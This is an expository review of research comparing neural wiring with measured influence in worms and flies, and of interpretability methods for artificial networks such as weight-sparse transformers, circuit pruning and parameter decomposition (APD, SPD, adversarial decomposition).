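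The wiring helped predict influence. Directly wired pairs were more likely to pass the test than pairs that could communicate only through other neurons, and the likelihood fell as the path grew longer. But a large fraction of the directly wired pairs counted as non-connected. The pairs that passed were on average 2.1 steps apart in the wiring diagram, so many influences must have travelled through other neurons or outside the wiring.

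#### Predicting influence from anatomy

A stimulus can travel along indirect paths, so a single synapse count doesn't fairly predict its effect. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They based connection strengths on synapse counts, inferred the signs from gene expression, and made standard assumptions about how neurons respond. They then stimulated each simulated neuron and compared the results with those from real neurons.

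Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses, but the overall agreement was poor. The simulation's R², a measure of fit that equals 1 for perfect predictions, was below 0, which means its predictions were worse than guessing the average response for every pair.

The researchers then fitted the strengths and signs of the connections in the wiring diagram to the measurements. The agreement improved but was still poor, so unknown weights were only part of the problem, although the fit relied on simplifying assumptions that may have been wrong.

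Randi and colleagues also recorded worms without stimulating them and noted which neurons tended to be active together. A simulation based on the measured influences predicted these correlations better than either the synapse counts or the simulation based on anatomy. It did best when they drove only six neurons, which they had chosen to give the best match.

### Signals outside the wiring

Neurons can also influence neurons they don't touch by releasing molecules, such as neuropeptides, that drift through the surrounding fluid. To see how much this matters, Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts one of the main ways of releasing these molecules. A smaller share of neuron pairs passed the test for a connection in the mutants than in normal worms. The mutants' responses agreed better with the anatomical simulation, but the agreement remained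 poor.

The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has only a few weak outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that stimulating it would have almost no effect on three types of neuron. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but the responses were weaker or absent in the mutants. All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces, and the shortest wired paths to them rely on single synaptic contacts that appear in only one of four mapped worms.

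A search of all the pairs found 53 that counted as connected in normal worms and as non-connected in the mutants. This is only about 4% of the 1,310 connections, but the search required strong evidence from both groups of worms and would miss neurons that communicate through both synapses and neuropeptides.

Sunil, Benali and Moutuou (2026), in *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling*, compared the worm's wiring with a map of 54,035 possible neuropeptide links. Each link joins a neuron that produces a peptide to one that has a receptor for it. About 78% of the links joined neurons whose wired communication was no stronger than in a randomly rewired network, and another 13% had no counterpart in the wired network. Three neurons that the worm can't survive without had few synapses but many neuropeptide links. The map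 comes from gene expression, so it shows which signals are possible but not which have an effect.

### Why a failed test doesn't prove there is no influence

Randi and colleagues describe their count of connections as a lower bound. Most pairs responded on some trials and not on others. A neuron that responds 30% of the time has a 49% chance of showing no response in two trials. Even the pairs classified as non-connected may have weak influences, because that test allowed differences of up to 1.2 standard deviations from unstimulated activity.

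The experiment also covered a narrow range of conditions. The worms could barely move, and the engineered strain was less active than normal worms. The researchers stimulated one neuron at a time, so they would have missed any connection that works only when two neurons are active together, or only when the worm is doing something else. Context does change the effect of a sensory neuron called ADL, which can make the worm avoid a pheromone through its chemical synapses or promote attraction to pheromones through its gap junctions.

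These limits help explain why influence seems sparser than wiring in the worm, although Sporns describes the brain's effective connectivity as much denser than its wiring. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, counted 3,250 wired connections among the 188 head neurons, or 9.2% of the possible ones, and only 1,151 measured influences, or 3.3%. But a single synaptic contact in any of four worms counted as a wired connection, while an influence had to pass a strict statistical test. About a third of the pairs had not been measured at all, so the figures don't establish that influence is sparser than wiring.

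#### Comparing groups and hubs

The two networks could have the same overall organisation even if many individual influences are missing, so Dvali and colleagues compared them using a method that groups neurons with similar patterns of connections. They found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the measured influences. The wiring still had more groups when they adjusted the thresholds to give both networks the same density.

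The groups also had mostly different members. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, the two networks scored 0.105. Forcing both networks to have the same number of groups lowered the score to almost zero. Each network also had a set of highly connected hub neurons that connected strongly to one another, but only one left-right pair, AVEL and AVER, belonged to both sets.

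The neurons of the pharynx, which the worm uses to feed, were the main exception. They formed a distinct group in both networks, probably because only two synaptic connections join them to the rest of the nervous system. Even so, the measured influences between the pharynx and other groups were much more extensive than expected from the wiring.

Simulations may help show which parts of the wiring matter most. Sar, Patton and colleagues (2026), in *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, stimulated neurons in a model of the worm and grouped those that responded similarly. Gap junctions largely determined the groups, even though they join only 514 pairs of neurons, compared with 2,194 directed connections through chemical synapses. This result depends on the model's assumptions about how strongly each type of connection acts, and Randi and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about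 such assumptions.

### What wiring has predicted successfully

Some predictions from wiring have held up in experiments. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a study that mapped one type of synapse onto 1,314 neurons in a fruit fly's nerve cord. The map suggested that a group of eight neurons influences the cells that trigger the fly's escape response, which nobody had reported before. When researchers activated the eight neurons with light, the escape cells became easier to excite.

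This prediction was about which cells to test and roughly what they would do. Predicting a whole circuit's activity is harder, and models that do it usually need more than the wiring.

Turaga, in *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system*, reports a model of the circuits that detect motion, with connectivity as its only biological measurement. The model's predictions agreed with measurements of neural activity in 26 studies. In the published version (Lappalainen and colleagues, 2024), the researchers set the unknown properties of the neurons and synapses by training the model to detect motion in videos. The model therefore relies on an assumption about what the circuit is for, as well as on the wiring. That assumption is reasonable for the fly's motion pathways, but harder to make for a circuit whose purpose nobody knows.

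In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) simulated more than 125,000 neurons without training the model on a task. They took the strength of each connection from its synapse count, inferred its sign from the neurotransmitter that the sending neuron probably uses, and gave every neuron the same electrical properties. When they stimulated the model's taste neurons, it correctly predicted other neurons that respond to taste and help start feeding. It did so without gap junctions or neuropeptides, which suggests that a fast reflex may depend on them less than RID's influence does.

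Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, relied more heavily on recordings. Their model covers 15 of the neurons that switch a worm between crawling forwards and backwards, and takes the activity of 112 others directly from data. They used the connectome mainly to rule out connections, and estimated the signs and strengths of the chemical synapses from 22 recordings, because synapse counts don't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and many of these synapses can do both. The model switched direction much as real worms do.

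Beiran and Litwin-Kumar studied how much extra information such models need in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They used one simulated network as a stand-in for the brain and trained a second, with the same wiring but different initial neuron properties, to do the same task. The second network often learned the task even though its neurons behaved differently from the first network's. Training it to match recordings from a small subset of the first network's neurons removed most of these differences. Researchers can also use the theory to help choose the most informative neurons to record.

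#### Weak connections in the human brain

Researchers can't count the synapses in a living person's brain, so they estimate the strength of connections between regions from MRI scans that track the movement of water along nerve fibres. These estimates span several orders of magnitude. Many studies discard the weakest connections because they are the most likely to be errors and because removing them has often made little difference. In one simulation of a rat's brain, removing roughly the weakest half of the connections hardly changed how signals spread.

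Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Overlooked weak structural connections support human cognition under nonlinear connectome scaling*, asked whether the scale itself was hiding the importance of weak connections. They used scans of 999 people to predict scores on cognitive tests, after replacing each connection strength w with

w^β.

If β is 1, the strengths stay the same. If β is less than 1, weak connections become stronger relative to strong ones. With β at 0.7, a connection 1,000 times as strong as another ends up only about 126 times as strong.

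The best value was about 0.70 for predicting general cognitive ability and 0.60 for memory. For crystallized intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge, it was 0.97, so rescaling made almost no difference. The connections didn't predict processing speed at all. The improvements were modest. After a correction for overlap between the repeated tests, the p-values were 0.037 for general ability and 0.032 for memory.

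The team also randomly rewired the weak connections, which made the predictions worse and suggests that those connections contain useful information. Disturbing the same share of the strongest connections worsened the predictions more. These tests show that weak connections help predict differences between people, but they didn't change anyone's brain, so they don't show whether the connections cause those differences.

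The exponent may also partly correct for how MRI measures connections. If the scans exaggerate the difference between strong and weak fibres, a smaller β would bring the estimates closer to the true strengths. An artificial network's weights need no such correction.

### How far does the comparison apply to artificial networks?

Much of the gap between wiring and influence in the worm comes from missing information. In an artificial network, we know the size and sign of every weight and the function that every unit applies. A copy with the same weights will reproduce the result of every intervention on the original, apart from rounding errors and any deliberate randomness. Randi and colleagues' simulation could not do this for the worm, even after they fitted the strengths and signs of its connections.

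| Reason wiring and influence differ | In the worm | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown strengths and signs | Yes | No |
| Unknown properties of individual neurons | Yes | No |
| Signals outside the mapped connections | Yes | No |
| Varying responses to the same stimulus | Yes | Usually not |
| Nonlinear responses and saturation | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect and redundant paths | Yes | Yes |
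| Dependence on the current state | Yes | Yes |

The weights of an artificial network determine its behaviour on any given input, even when nobody can work out that behaviour by looking at them, whereas the worm's wiring diagram doesn't determine the worm's behaviour without further measurements. Evidence that a connectome is insufficient supports the narrower point that the presence or strength of a connection can be a poor guide to its influence, but it isn't evidence that a model's weights are insufficient too.

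State is one problem that remains. A transformer calculates its attention again for every input, so no stored weight gives the strength of the connection between two particular tokens. As with ADL, a signal's route depends on the context, but in a transformer we can calculate that route.

Virtual weights are a partial counterpart to neuropeptides. Sunil and colleagues found possible links by matching the peptides some neurons produce with the receptors others have, much as a virtual weight matches what one layer writes with what a later layer reads. A transformer's weights include both the writing and the reading, so we can calculate every virtual weight, but a map of synapses leaves neuropeptides out. In both cases, a possible link may have no noticeable effect, since many virtual weights are interference and many neurons with matching peptides and receptors may rarely or never influence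 each other.

#### Lesion studies of artificial networks

Neuroscientists have compared wiring with influence in artificial networks, where the wiring is fully known. *Causal Influences Decouple From Their Underlying Network Structure In Echo State Networks* (2022) studies echo state networks, recurrent networks whose internal connections stay fixed while training adjusts only the weights that map the network's activity to an output.

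Removing one node at a time would miss redundancy, so the study removed nodes in many combinations. The method, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. If every node is removed and the nodes are then added back one at a time, a node's score is the change when it is added back, averaged over all possible orders.

For an "or" gate with two active inputs, the input that returns first turns the gate on and the other adds nothing. Each input returns first in half of the orders, so each scores 1/2, whereas removing them one at a time would give both a score of 0. The inputs of an "and" gate also score 1/2 each, since the gate turns on only when the second one returns. The method therefore detects both kinds of joint effect, but the scores alone don't distinguish them. With many units there are far too many orders to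 test, so researchers have to sample them.

The same method measures one node's influence on another by using the second node's activity as the output. The echo state network had sparse connections, but every node could influence others, according to a summary of a talk about the work on the seminar listing site World Wide. In a network with well-chosen settings, influence between nodes depended little on which ones were directly connected. Influence followed the wiring much more closely in a network with the same pattern of connections but poorly chosen settings.

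Indirect paths explain how so few connections can have such wide effects. If each of 1,000 nodes connects to 10 others, a signal from one node can reach up to 100 nodes in two steps and all 1,000 in three. Whether the signal has a noticeable effect after several steps depends on how much each step amplifies or weakens it, so the network's settings matter as well as its wiring.

Here a few connections produce many influences, which is the reverse of a dense network performing a sparse computation. The case is also somewhat special because training never changed the internal connections, so they couldn't become specialised for the task, and signals could circulate through them repeatedly. In a transformer, a signal passes through each layer only once while the model processes a token. Still, the study shows that the gap between wiring and influence doesn't depend on hidden chemicals or unknown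 synapses.

A related study, *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, uses lesions to test whether a unit's activity reveals what it contributes to the output. In both simple examples and artificial neural networks, activity often failed to reveal this, because later units can transform the signal. Suppose a unit alternates between −1 and +1 and the next unit squares its value. The second unit's output is always 1, so a recording would show no relationship between the two. Setting the first unit to 0 changes the second unit's output to 0, which shows that the second depends on the first.

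## Does training with few weights expose the real circuits?

Researchers can choose how to train an artificial network, so if dense weights hide sparse computations, they can train one with few weights from the start. They can't redesign a worm's wiring in this way to make it easier to read.

Gao and colleagues trained small transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code written by larger language models. After every training step, they kept the largest entries of each weight matrix, the same fraction in every matrix, and set the rest to zero. They began with dense matrices and lowered that fraction steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

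This is magnitude pruning repeated throughout training, so the network can adapt to each removal. A removed weight can also return, because zeroed weights still receive updates. If the smallest surviving weight in a matrix is 0.001 and a zeroed weight moves to 0.002, the new weight is kept and the smaller one is set to zero.

The constraint also gives the residual stream a preferred set of axes, because rotating the stream would fill the sparse matrices with nonzero entries. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few of the stream's coordinates, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many coordinates.

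### What sparsity costs

In a model of fixed total size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping that number fixed improves both. Gao and colleagues therefore favour very wide models with very few connections per unit.

Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip multiplies dense blocks of numbers about 16 times as fast as it does other arithmetic, and scattered nonzero weights don't form dense blocks. When they announced the work, Gao and colleagues said that frontier models will probably never be trained this way. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field,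 still lists the compute requirement as an obstacle, along with the difficulty of keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

### Learning which nodes to keep

A sparse model still has far more connections than any one behaviour needs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue some Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, the right choice depends on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

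For each task, they searched for a small set of nodes that could do the job. A node is a neuron, one coordinate of a head's query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node i gets a number τ_i. If τ_i is positive, the node works normally, and otherwise its activation stays at its average over the training text. The search adjusts these numbers to minimise

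task loss + c × (number of nodes kept),

where c sets the price of a node. Small changes in τ_i usually do nothing, because the node stays on or off, so the true slope is almost always zero. The search uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. Afterwards, the researchers change the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches the target loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

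At the same pretraining loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks. They also passed the tests of sufficiency and necessity described at the start of this report.

### A circuit with nine connections

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The opening quotation mark's embedding writes to the residual stream, using different coordinates for single and double marks.
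2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these coordinates. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, so it records the type.
3. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second neuron's as its value. The query at the end of the string is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.
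4. A positive copied value raises the logit of a double mark, and a negative one raises that of a single mark.

If the opening mark's attention score were 10 and the scores of 50 other tokens were 0, the mark would receive 99.8% of the attention, so the distance between the two marks would hardly matter.

Since the two neurons and the head's two channels have only 41 edges in total, Gao and colleagues think someone could find this circuit without any examples of the task. They are less hopeful about a circuit that counts nested brackets. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and other parts they left out of their description have another 1,217.

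### A prediction from the bracket circuit

In the bracket circuit, one attention head averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head triggers a double closing bracket if the average is high enough.

Suppose the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with two open brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model closes only one. A comment full of unmatched brackets before a flat list should raise the average and make the model close two brackets instead of one.

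Both mistakes occurred in the unpruned model. This is stronger evidence than a low task loss, because the researchers predicted the failures from the circuit and then looked for them on a different kind of input.

### Circuits that the original model doesn't use

In 2026, a researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, to choose "him" or "her" in a sentence with two names, and to decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark. The main result mostly held. Sparse models had smaller circuits on both pronoun tasks, but on the question task only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable.

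Several tests suggested that the circuits didn't show how the model works. The first used a nonsense task, in which the correct next word after a phrase like "when Leo went home," was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The model had no reason to learn this rule, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so a circuit for the real behaviour was easier to find.

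The number of possible circuits helps explain this. In a model with 10,000 nodes, there are about 10^87 ways to choose 30 of them, so some combination may produce almost any simple pattern. Earlier researchers had even obtained good results on vision tasks by masking networks with random weights.

The second problem was a missing attention pattern. In the original model, a head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The pruned circuit for the "he" or "she" task had no query or key nodes, so the same head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the search had kept value nodes that were active on names and almost inactive on other tokens. It therefore left out the attention step that the original model uses to find the name.

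Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was positive on male names in the original model but negative on female names in the circuit. This change could be fairly harmless. Suppose a node adds a signal of 1 for all names to a signal of −1 for female names, so its value is 1 for male names and 0 for female names. Removing the signal for all names changes these values to 0 and −1, which still distinguishes the two groups. Other changes are more serious. For example, one node identified questions after pruning, but its value in the original model didn't predict whether a sentence was a question.

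The last test asked whether circuits generalise like the model they came from. The model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with the pronoun for the first name. During the search, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

| Names | Right answer | Match the first name | Use the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
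| Leo, Mia | him | him | him |
| Leo, Samuel | him | him | her |

The original model was right on 81% of sentences with two names of the same gender, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule, giving almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched.

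Necessity tests might miss these errors. They show that the original model needs a circuit's nodes, but the model may use those nodes differently than the circuit does.

### How normalisation helps a small circuit

Part of the problem comes from normalisation, which can amplify whatever remains after an ablation. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the stream is perpendicular to that direction, with a length of 24. The total length is 26, so normalising reduces the signal for the right answer from 10 to 10/26, or about 0.38.

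Now suppose the search keeps one of the ten nodes and a tenth of the rest. The signal is 1 and the total length is 2.6, so the result is again 0.38, and one node appears to contribute as much as all ten did. If we divide by the original length of 26 instead, the node contributes only 0.04.

When the researcher fixed the scales at their original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better to names of the same gender in the larger of two models, but worse in the smaller one.

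Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged that their circuits weren't fully faithful. They argued that putting a model into unnatural states should hurt its performance more often than it helps. That seems right when nodes are removed at random, but the search looks for cases where removing them happens to help.

The criticism has limits too. The replication mostly set removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. The researcher later suspected that using averages would have been more faithful but would have required about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. One respondent proposed testing circuits against random or adversarial choices of which other nodes to remove. The researcher concluded that the pruning method is flawed, and that the results provide little evidence about whether sparse training is a good idea.

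### Testing single weights without a circuit

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* provides evidence about sparse training that doesn't depend on pruning for a task. Its method removes one MLP weight, finds the tokens where the predictions change most, and has a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One rule was that the weight matters when the current token is "import" or "from".

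To test a rule, the researchers restore the weight only where the rule applies. This has to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else may undo at most 25%. A rule that applies to more than half of all tokens doesn't count. These are the shares of nonzero weights whose rules reliably passed on ten new samples of text:

| Model | Share of weights |
|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python | 15% |
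| Weight-sparse, stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

The two story models come from the replication and have the same architecture, so they give the fairest comparison. But the test shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most of the rules involve only one or two tokens. Single weights in dense models also tend to have tiny effects, which are hard to distinguish from noise. The low scores of these weights may mean that a single weight is the wrong unit to explain, as we would expect if features share weights.

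### Removing weights after training

In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether sparsity alone makes computations simpler by pruning ordinary trained image classifiers, removing 70% or 90% of their weights and then retraining them. To account for the problems above, the search for each class's circuit aimed to reproduce the model's own decisions instead of the correct labels, and it never let normalisation divide by less than in the full model. Zhang then compared circuits that matched their models equally well.

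Pruning didn't make the circuits smaller. Circuits in the dense model used 15.0% of its nodes on average (about 11,000), and those in the pruned models used 15.6–15.9%. Without the limit on normalisation, the pruned models' circuits could look smaller.

The circuits in the pruned models did contain fewer weights, about a third as many at 70% sparsity and a ninth as many at 90%, but only because pruning had removed weights everywhere. The same effect could account for part of the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues found, since they counted edges. It probably doesn't account for all of the difference, because the circuits in the replication were still smaller on two of the three tasks when measured in nodes.

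Zhang suggests that training under a sparsity constraint can organise a computation around few connections, while pruning after training only removes weights from a computation that was organised differently. No one has tested this by training the same image classifier with sparse weights from the start.

Sparse training may also work well only when nearly all the weights are zero. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of GPT-2 Small with about 68% of its weights at zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest Python models. On two of four tasks, removing the circuits they found barely hurt performance or even improved it, so those circuits weren't necessary.

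They compared this model with a version of the ordinary GPT-2 Small in which they had replaced each weight matrix with a product of two sparse ones and adjusted the remaining values. The rewritten model had as many nonzero weights as the sparse model and nearly the same loss (3.44 against 3.45), but rewriting it took less than 1% as much text as training the sparse model. The rewritten model's circuits were necessary on all four tasks. At this level of sparsity, starting from a dense model was more successful than training a sparse one.

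### Sparse connections between transcoder features

Another approach leaves the dense model unchanged and trains a sparsely connected replacement for it. *Sparsely connected cross layer transcoders* describes a way to train transcoders so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Every virtual weight between two features gets a learned on/off mask, and training penalises the number of masks left on. This could remove interference weights during training rather than afterwards.

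In each training step, the transcoders run once on the original model's activations and once using only the permitted connections. A penalty on differences between the two runs discourages the sparse version from learning a different way to get the right output.

In Pythia-70M, many features and connections made sense when features had a median of about 100 connections. But many other features never became active, and errors built up from layer to layer. The sparse version also borrowed its attention patterns and normalisation scales from the original model, so it didn't explain them. Some features had too many connections because a concept had split into several features. For example, a later feature might need separate connections from "elephant", "lizard" and "cat" when one from "animal" would do. The author doubted that the results gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights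 of ordinary transcoders, and expected clear gains only below about 20 connections per feature.

Transcoders may also find the wrong features. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested them on a story-writing model whose MLP layers allow only 8 of 8,192 neurons to be active on each token. These neurons are fairly easy to interpret, so they can be treated as the true features. The transcoder's learned output vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the closest neuron's output vector, much better than the 0.47 for a sparse autoencoder but not an exact match.

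### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues tried to connect dense and weight-sparse models directly. Starting from a trained dense model, they trained a weight-sparse one together with a set of bridges between the two. Before each attention or MLP layer, one bridge translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and another translates in the other direction.

Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also runs mixtures of the two models, in which one model handles the early layers, a bridge translates the result, and the other model finishes. Either model can go first, and the mixture should make the same predictions as the dense model. Each mixture switches models only once, because allowing any combination across eight layers would give 256 mixtures.

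The researchers then used the sparse model to control the dense one. They chose a coordinate that records the type of quotation mark, calculated how much it differs between single and double marks, and translated that difference through the bridge. When they added the result to the dense model's stream on a string with double marks, the probability of a single mark rose steeply. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model treat a line ending in "return True" as if it ended in "while True". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

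These tests show that the dense model's activations contain directions that correspond to readable parts of the sparse model, and that changing those directions has roughly the expected effect. They don't show that the dense model normally uses them, because Makelov and colleagues found that patching a direction can work through a pathway that is usually inactive. The researchers also chose the two coordinates by hand.

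Even perfect bridges would compare the models only between layers, so they could miss differences within a layer. For example, a layer in one model could compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), while the corresponding layer in the other computes it as 2 × ReLU(x) − x. The two layers would always produce the same output from the same input, even though they use different units and weights.

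### Can a sparse circuit explain a dense model?

Gao and colleagues also offer weak evidence that sparse and dense models work alike. Largely the same tokens are hard for both, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models trained from different starting points. This evidence is weak because some tokens are hard to predict by any method.

The bracket circuit gives better evidence. Dense models of similar ability also failed to close long nested lists properly, as expected if they average over the context in the same way. Long lists could be difficult for other reasons, but a prediction based on a sparse model's circuit correctly identified a mistake in dense models.

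Korznikov and colleagues show how a dense layer could hide a sparse computation. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to copy one of their 8,192-neuron sparse layers. Each sparse neuron's activity corresponded mainly to about 20 dense neurons, while each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. The dense neurons' weights partly resembled averages of the weights of the sparse neurons they mixed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control. Superposition predicts this pattern. But the dense layer was trained only to imitate a sparse one, so the experiment can't show that ordinary dense models develop in the same way.

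The sixteenfold difference in circuit size is a reason for caution about applying circuits found in sparse models to dense ones. If the dense model performed the same steps with the same units and only had extra, unused weights, the search should have found equally small circuits in both. Either the dense model computes something different, or it performs the same steps in a form that takes many more connections to represent. A circuit from a sparse model is therefore a hypothesis about a dense one, and the way to test it is to run the dense model on inputs where the hypothesis predicts unexpected behavior.

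## Can the parameters of a dense model be split into simple parts?

Parameter decomposition writes the weights of a trained dense model as a sum of parts, without changing the model. Researchers hope that the model needs only a few of these parts for any one input, even though almost none of its weights are zero.

Here is a small matrix that splits in this way:

| | Sum part | Difference part | Whole matrix |
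|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 2, −2 | 3, −1 |
| Row 2 | 1, 1 | −2, 2 | −1, 3 |

Both parts have rank one, so each reads a single direction of the input and writes a single direction of the output. On the input (1, 1), the difference part gives zero and the sum part gives the whole output, (2, 2). On (1, −1), only the difference part contributes, and the output is (4, −4). If the data contain only multiples of these two inputs, at most one part contributes at a time. Both parts would contribute on an input of (1, 0).

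Singular value decomposition would find the same two parts, but it can't produce more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, and superposition requires more. The pentagon network stores five features in two dimensions using a 2-by-5 matrix, and it uses each column only when that column's feature is active. The natural parts are therefore five matrices, each with one of the columns and zeros everywhere else, but singular value decomposition would give at most two.

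### Three aims and a first method

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) sets three aims for a decomposition. The parts should add up to the original weights, the model should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each part should be as simple as possible. Each aim rules out a useless decomposition. If the parts didn't have to add up to the original weights, they might have nothing to do with the model. If the model could use any number of parts, each weight could count as a part. If parts could be complicated, the whole model could count as one part.

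In their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), each part is a full set of weights for the whole model, so it can span several layers. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the original model and estimate how much each part contributes to the output, by multiplying each of the part's weights by the slope of the output with respect to that weight and adding up the products.
2. Add together the k parts with the highest scores and run the model with only those weights.
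3. Adjust the parts to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties: the gap between the sum of all the parts and the original weights, the gap between the outputs of the two runs, and the complexity of the active parts.

The complexity penalty raises the singular values of each active part's matrices to a power p between 0 and 1, then adds them up. With p = 0.5, one singular value of 4 gives a penalty of 2, while two singular values of 2 give 2.83, so the penalty favours parts of low rank.

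Braun and colleagues tested APD on toy networks whose correct parts they believed they knew. In the pentagon network, the parts pointed in almost the same directions as the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but were only 89% as long. A second network used 50 neurons to compute x + ReLU(x) for 100 different inputs. APD found a part for each of the 100 functions, even though the functions shared neurons. Removing half of the parts barely changed the output if the active input's part remained, but caused a large error if that part was removed. Some parts also partly computed a second function, which happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

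Braun and colleagues considered APD suitable only for toy models. Every part takes as much memory as the model itself, so in the worst case memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters. Researchers also have to choose k, the number of active parts, before they know how many the model uses.

### Removing parts at random

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD) makes the parts much smaller. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

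W ≈ Σ U_c V_cᵀ,

where V_c is the direction that part c reads and U_c is the direction it writes. For a 768-by-3,072 matrix, a full-size part has about 2.4 million numbers and a rank-one part has 3,840. Researchers can later group parts that the model always needs together.

SPD also drops the slope estimate and the fixed k. For each part, a small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 on the current input. Training multiplies the part by a mask,

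m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with an importance of 1 stays intact, one with an importance of 0.3 keeps at least 30% of its strength, and one with an importance of 0 can have any strength from full to none. The masked model has to reproduce the original output, while a penalty on the importances pushes them towards zero. A part therefore keeps a high importance only if weakening it would change the output.

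It would be simpler to remove all the unimportant parts completely and check the output once, but parts that cancel would pass that test. Suppose three parts contribute 1, 5 and −5:

| Parts present | Output |
|---|---|
| All three | 1 |
| Only the 1 | 1 |
| The 1 and the 5 | 6 |
| The 1 and the −5 | −4 |

The original model computes two large contributions, the 5 and the −5, that have to cancel. Removing both together leaves the output unchanged, which suggests a circuit with a single part. But when the two are masked independently at random, the output is off by about 2 on a typical run, so training has to mark both as important.

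SPD combines the two routes to a circuit by describing a model in terms of its weights and using interventions to choose the description. Most ablation studies start with units, such as neurons or attention heads, and then test which ones matter. SPD instead learns which directions in the weights to ablate while learning when they matter. The drawback is that the choice of parts depends on the training data, even though the parts add up to the same weights for every input.

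On the toy networks, SPD was more accurate than APD. Its parts for the pentagon network had an average cosine similarity of 1.000 to the true columns and were 99% as long. It also succeeded on two networks where APD had failed, including one that computes 102 functions with 51 neurons across three layers. The results for the multi-layer networks still varied with the random starting point.

### Searching for the worst combination

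Random masks rarely remove the most damaging combination of parts. Suppose a model has 100 parts with an importance of zero, where half contribute 0.1 to the output and the other half contribute −0.1. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.3, but removing exactly the 50 negative parts shifts it by 5.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore added an adversary, a search that adjusts the masks step by step to make the output as wrong as possible. Training changes the parts and their importances until the search can no longer make the output badly wrong. The method, developed mainly at the interpretability company Goodfire, is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

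The adversary can weaken parts but not strengthen or reverse them. It can't reduce a part's strength below its importance, so it can't weaken parts with an importance of 1. It also gets a limited number of steps. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluated the finished decomposition, the adversary had to use one value of r per part for a whole batch of 128 passages, so it couldn't vary the values from token to token.

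Without limits, the test would be too strict. The 100 small contributions above could be interference from circuits that are idle on this input, and a strong enough search can always find ablations that make them add up. To pass, a decomposition would have to count many idle circuits as important. Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which ablations a researcher might realistically want to perform.

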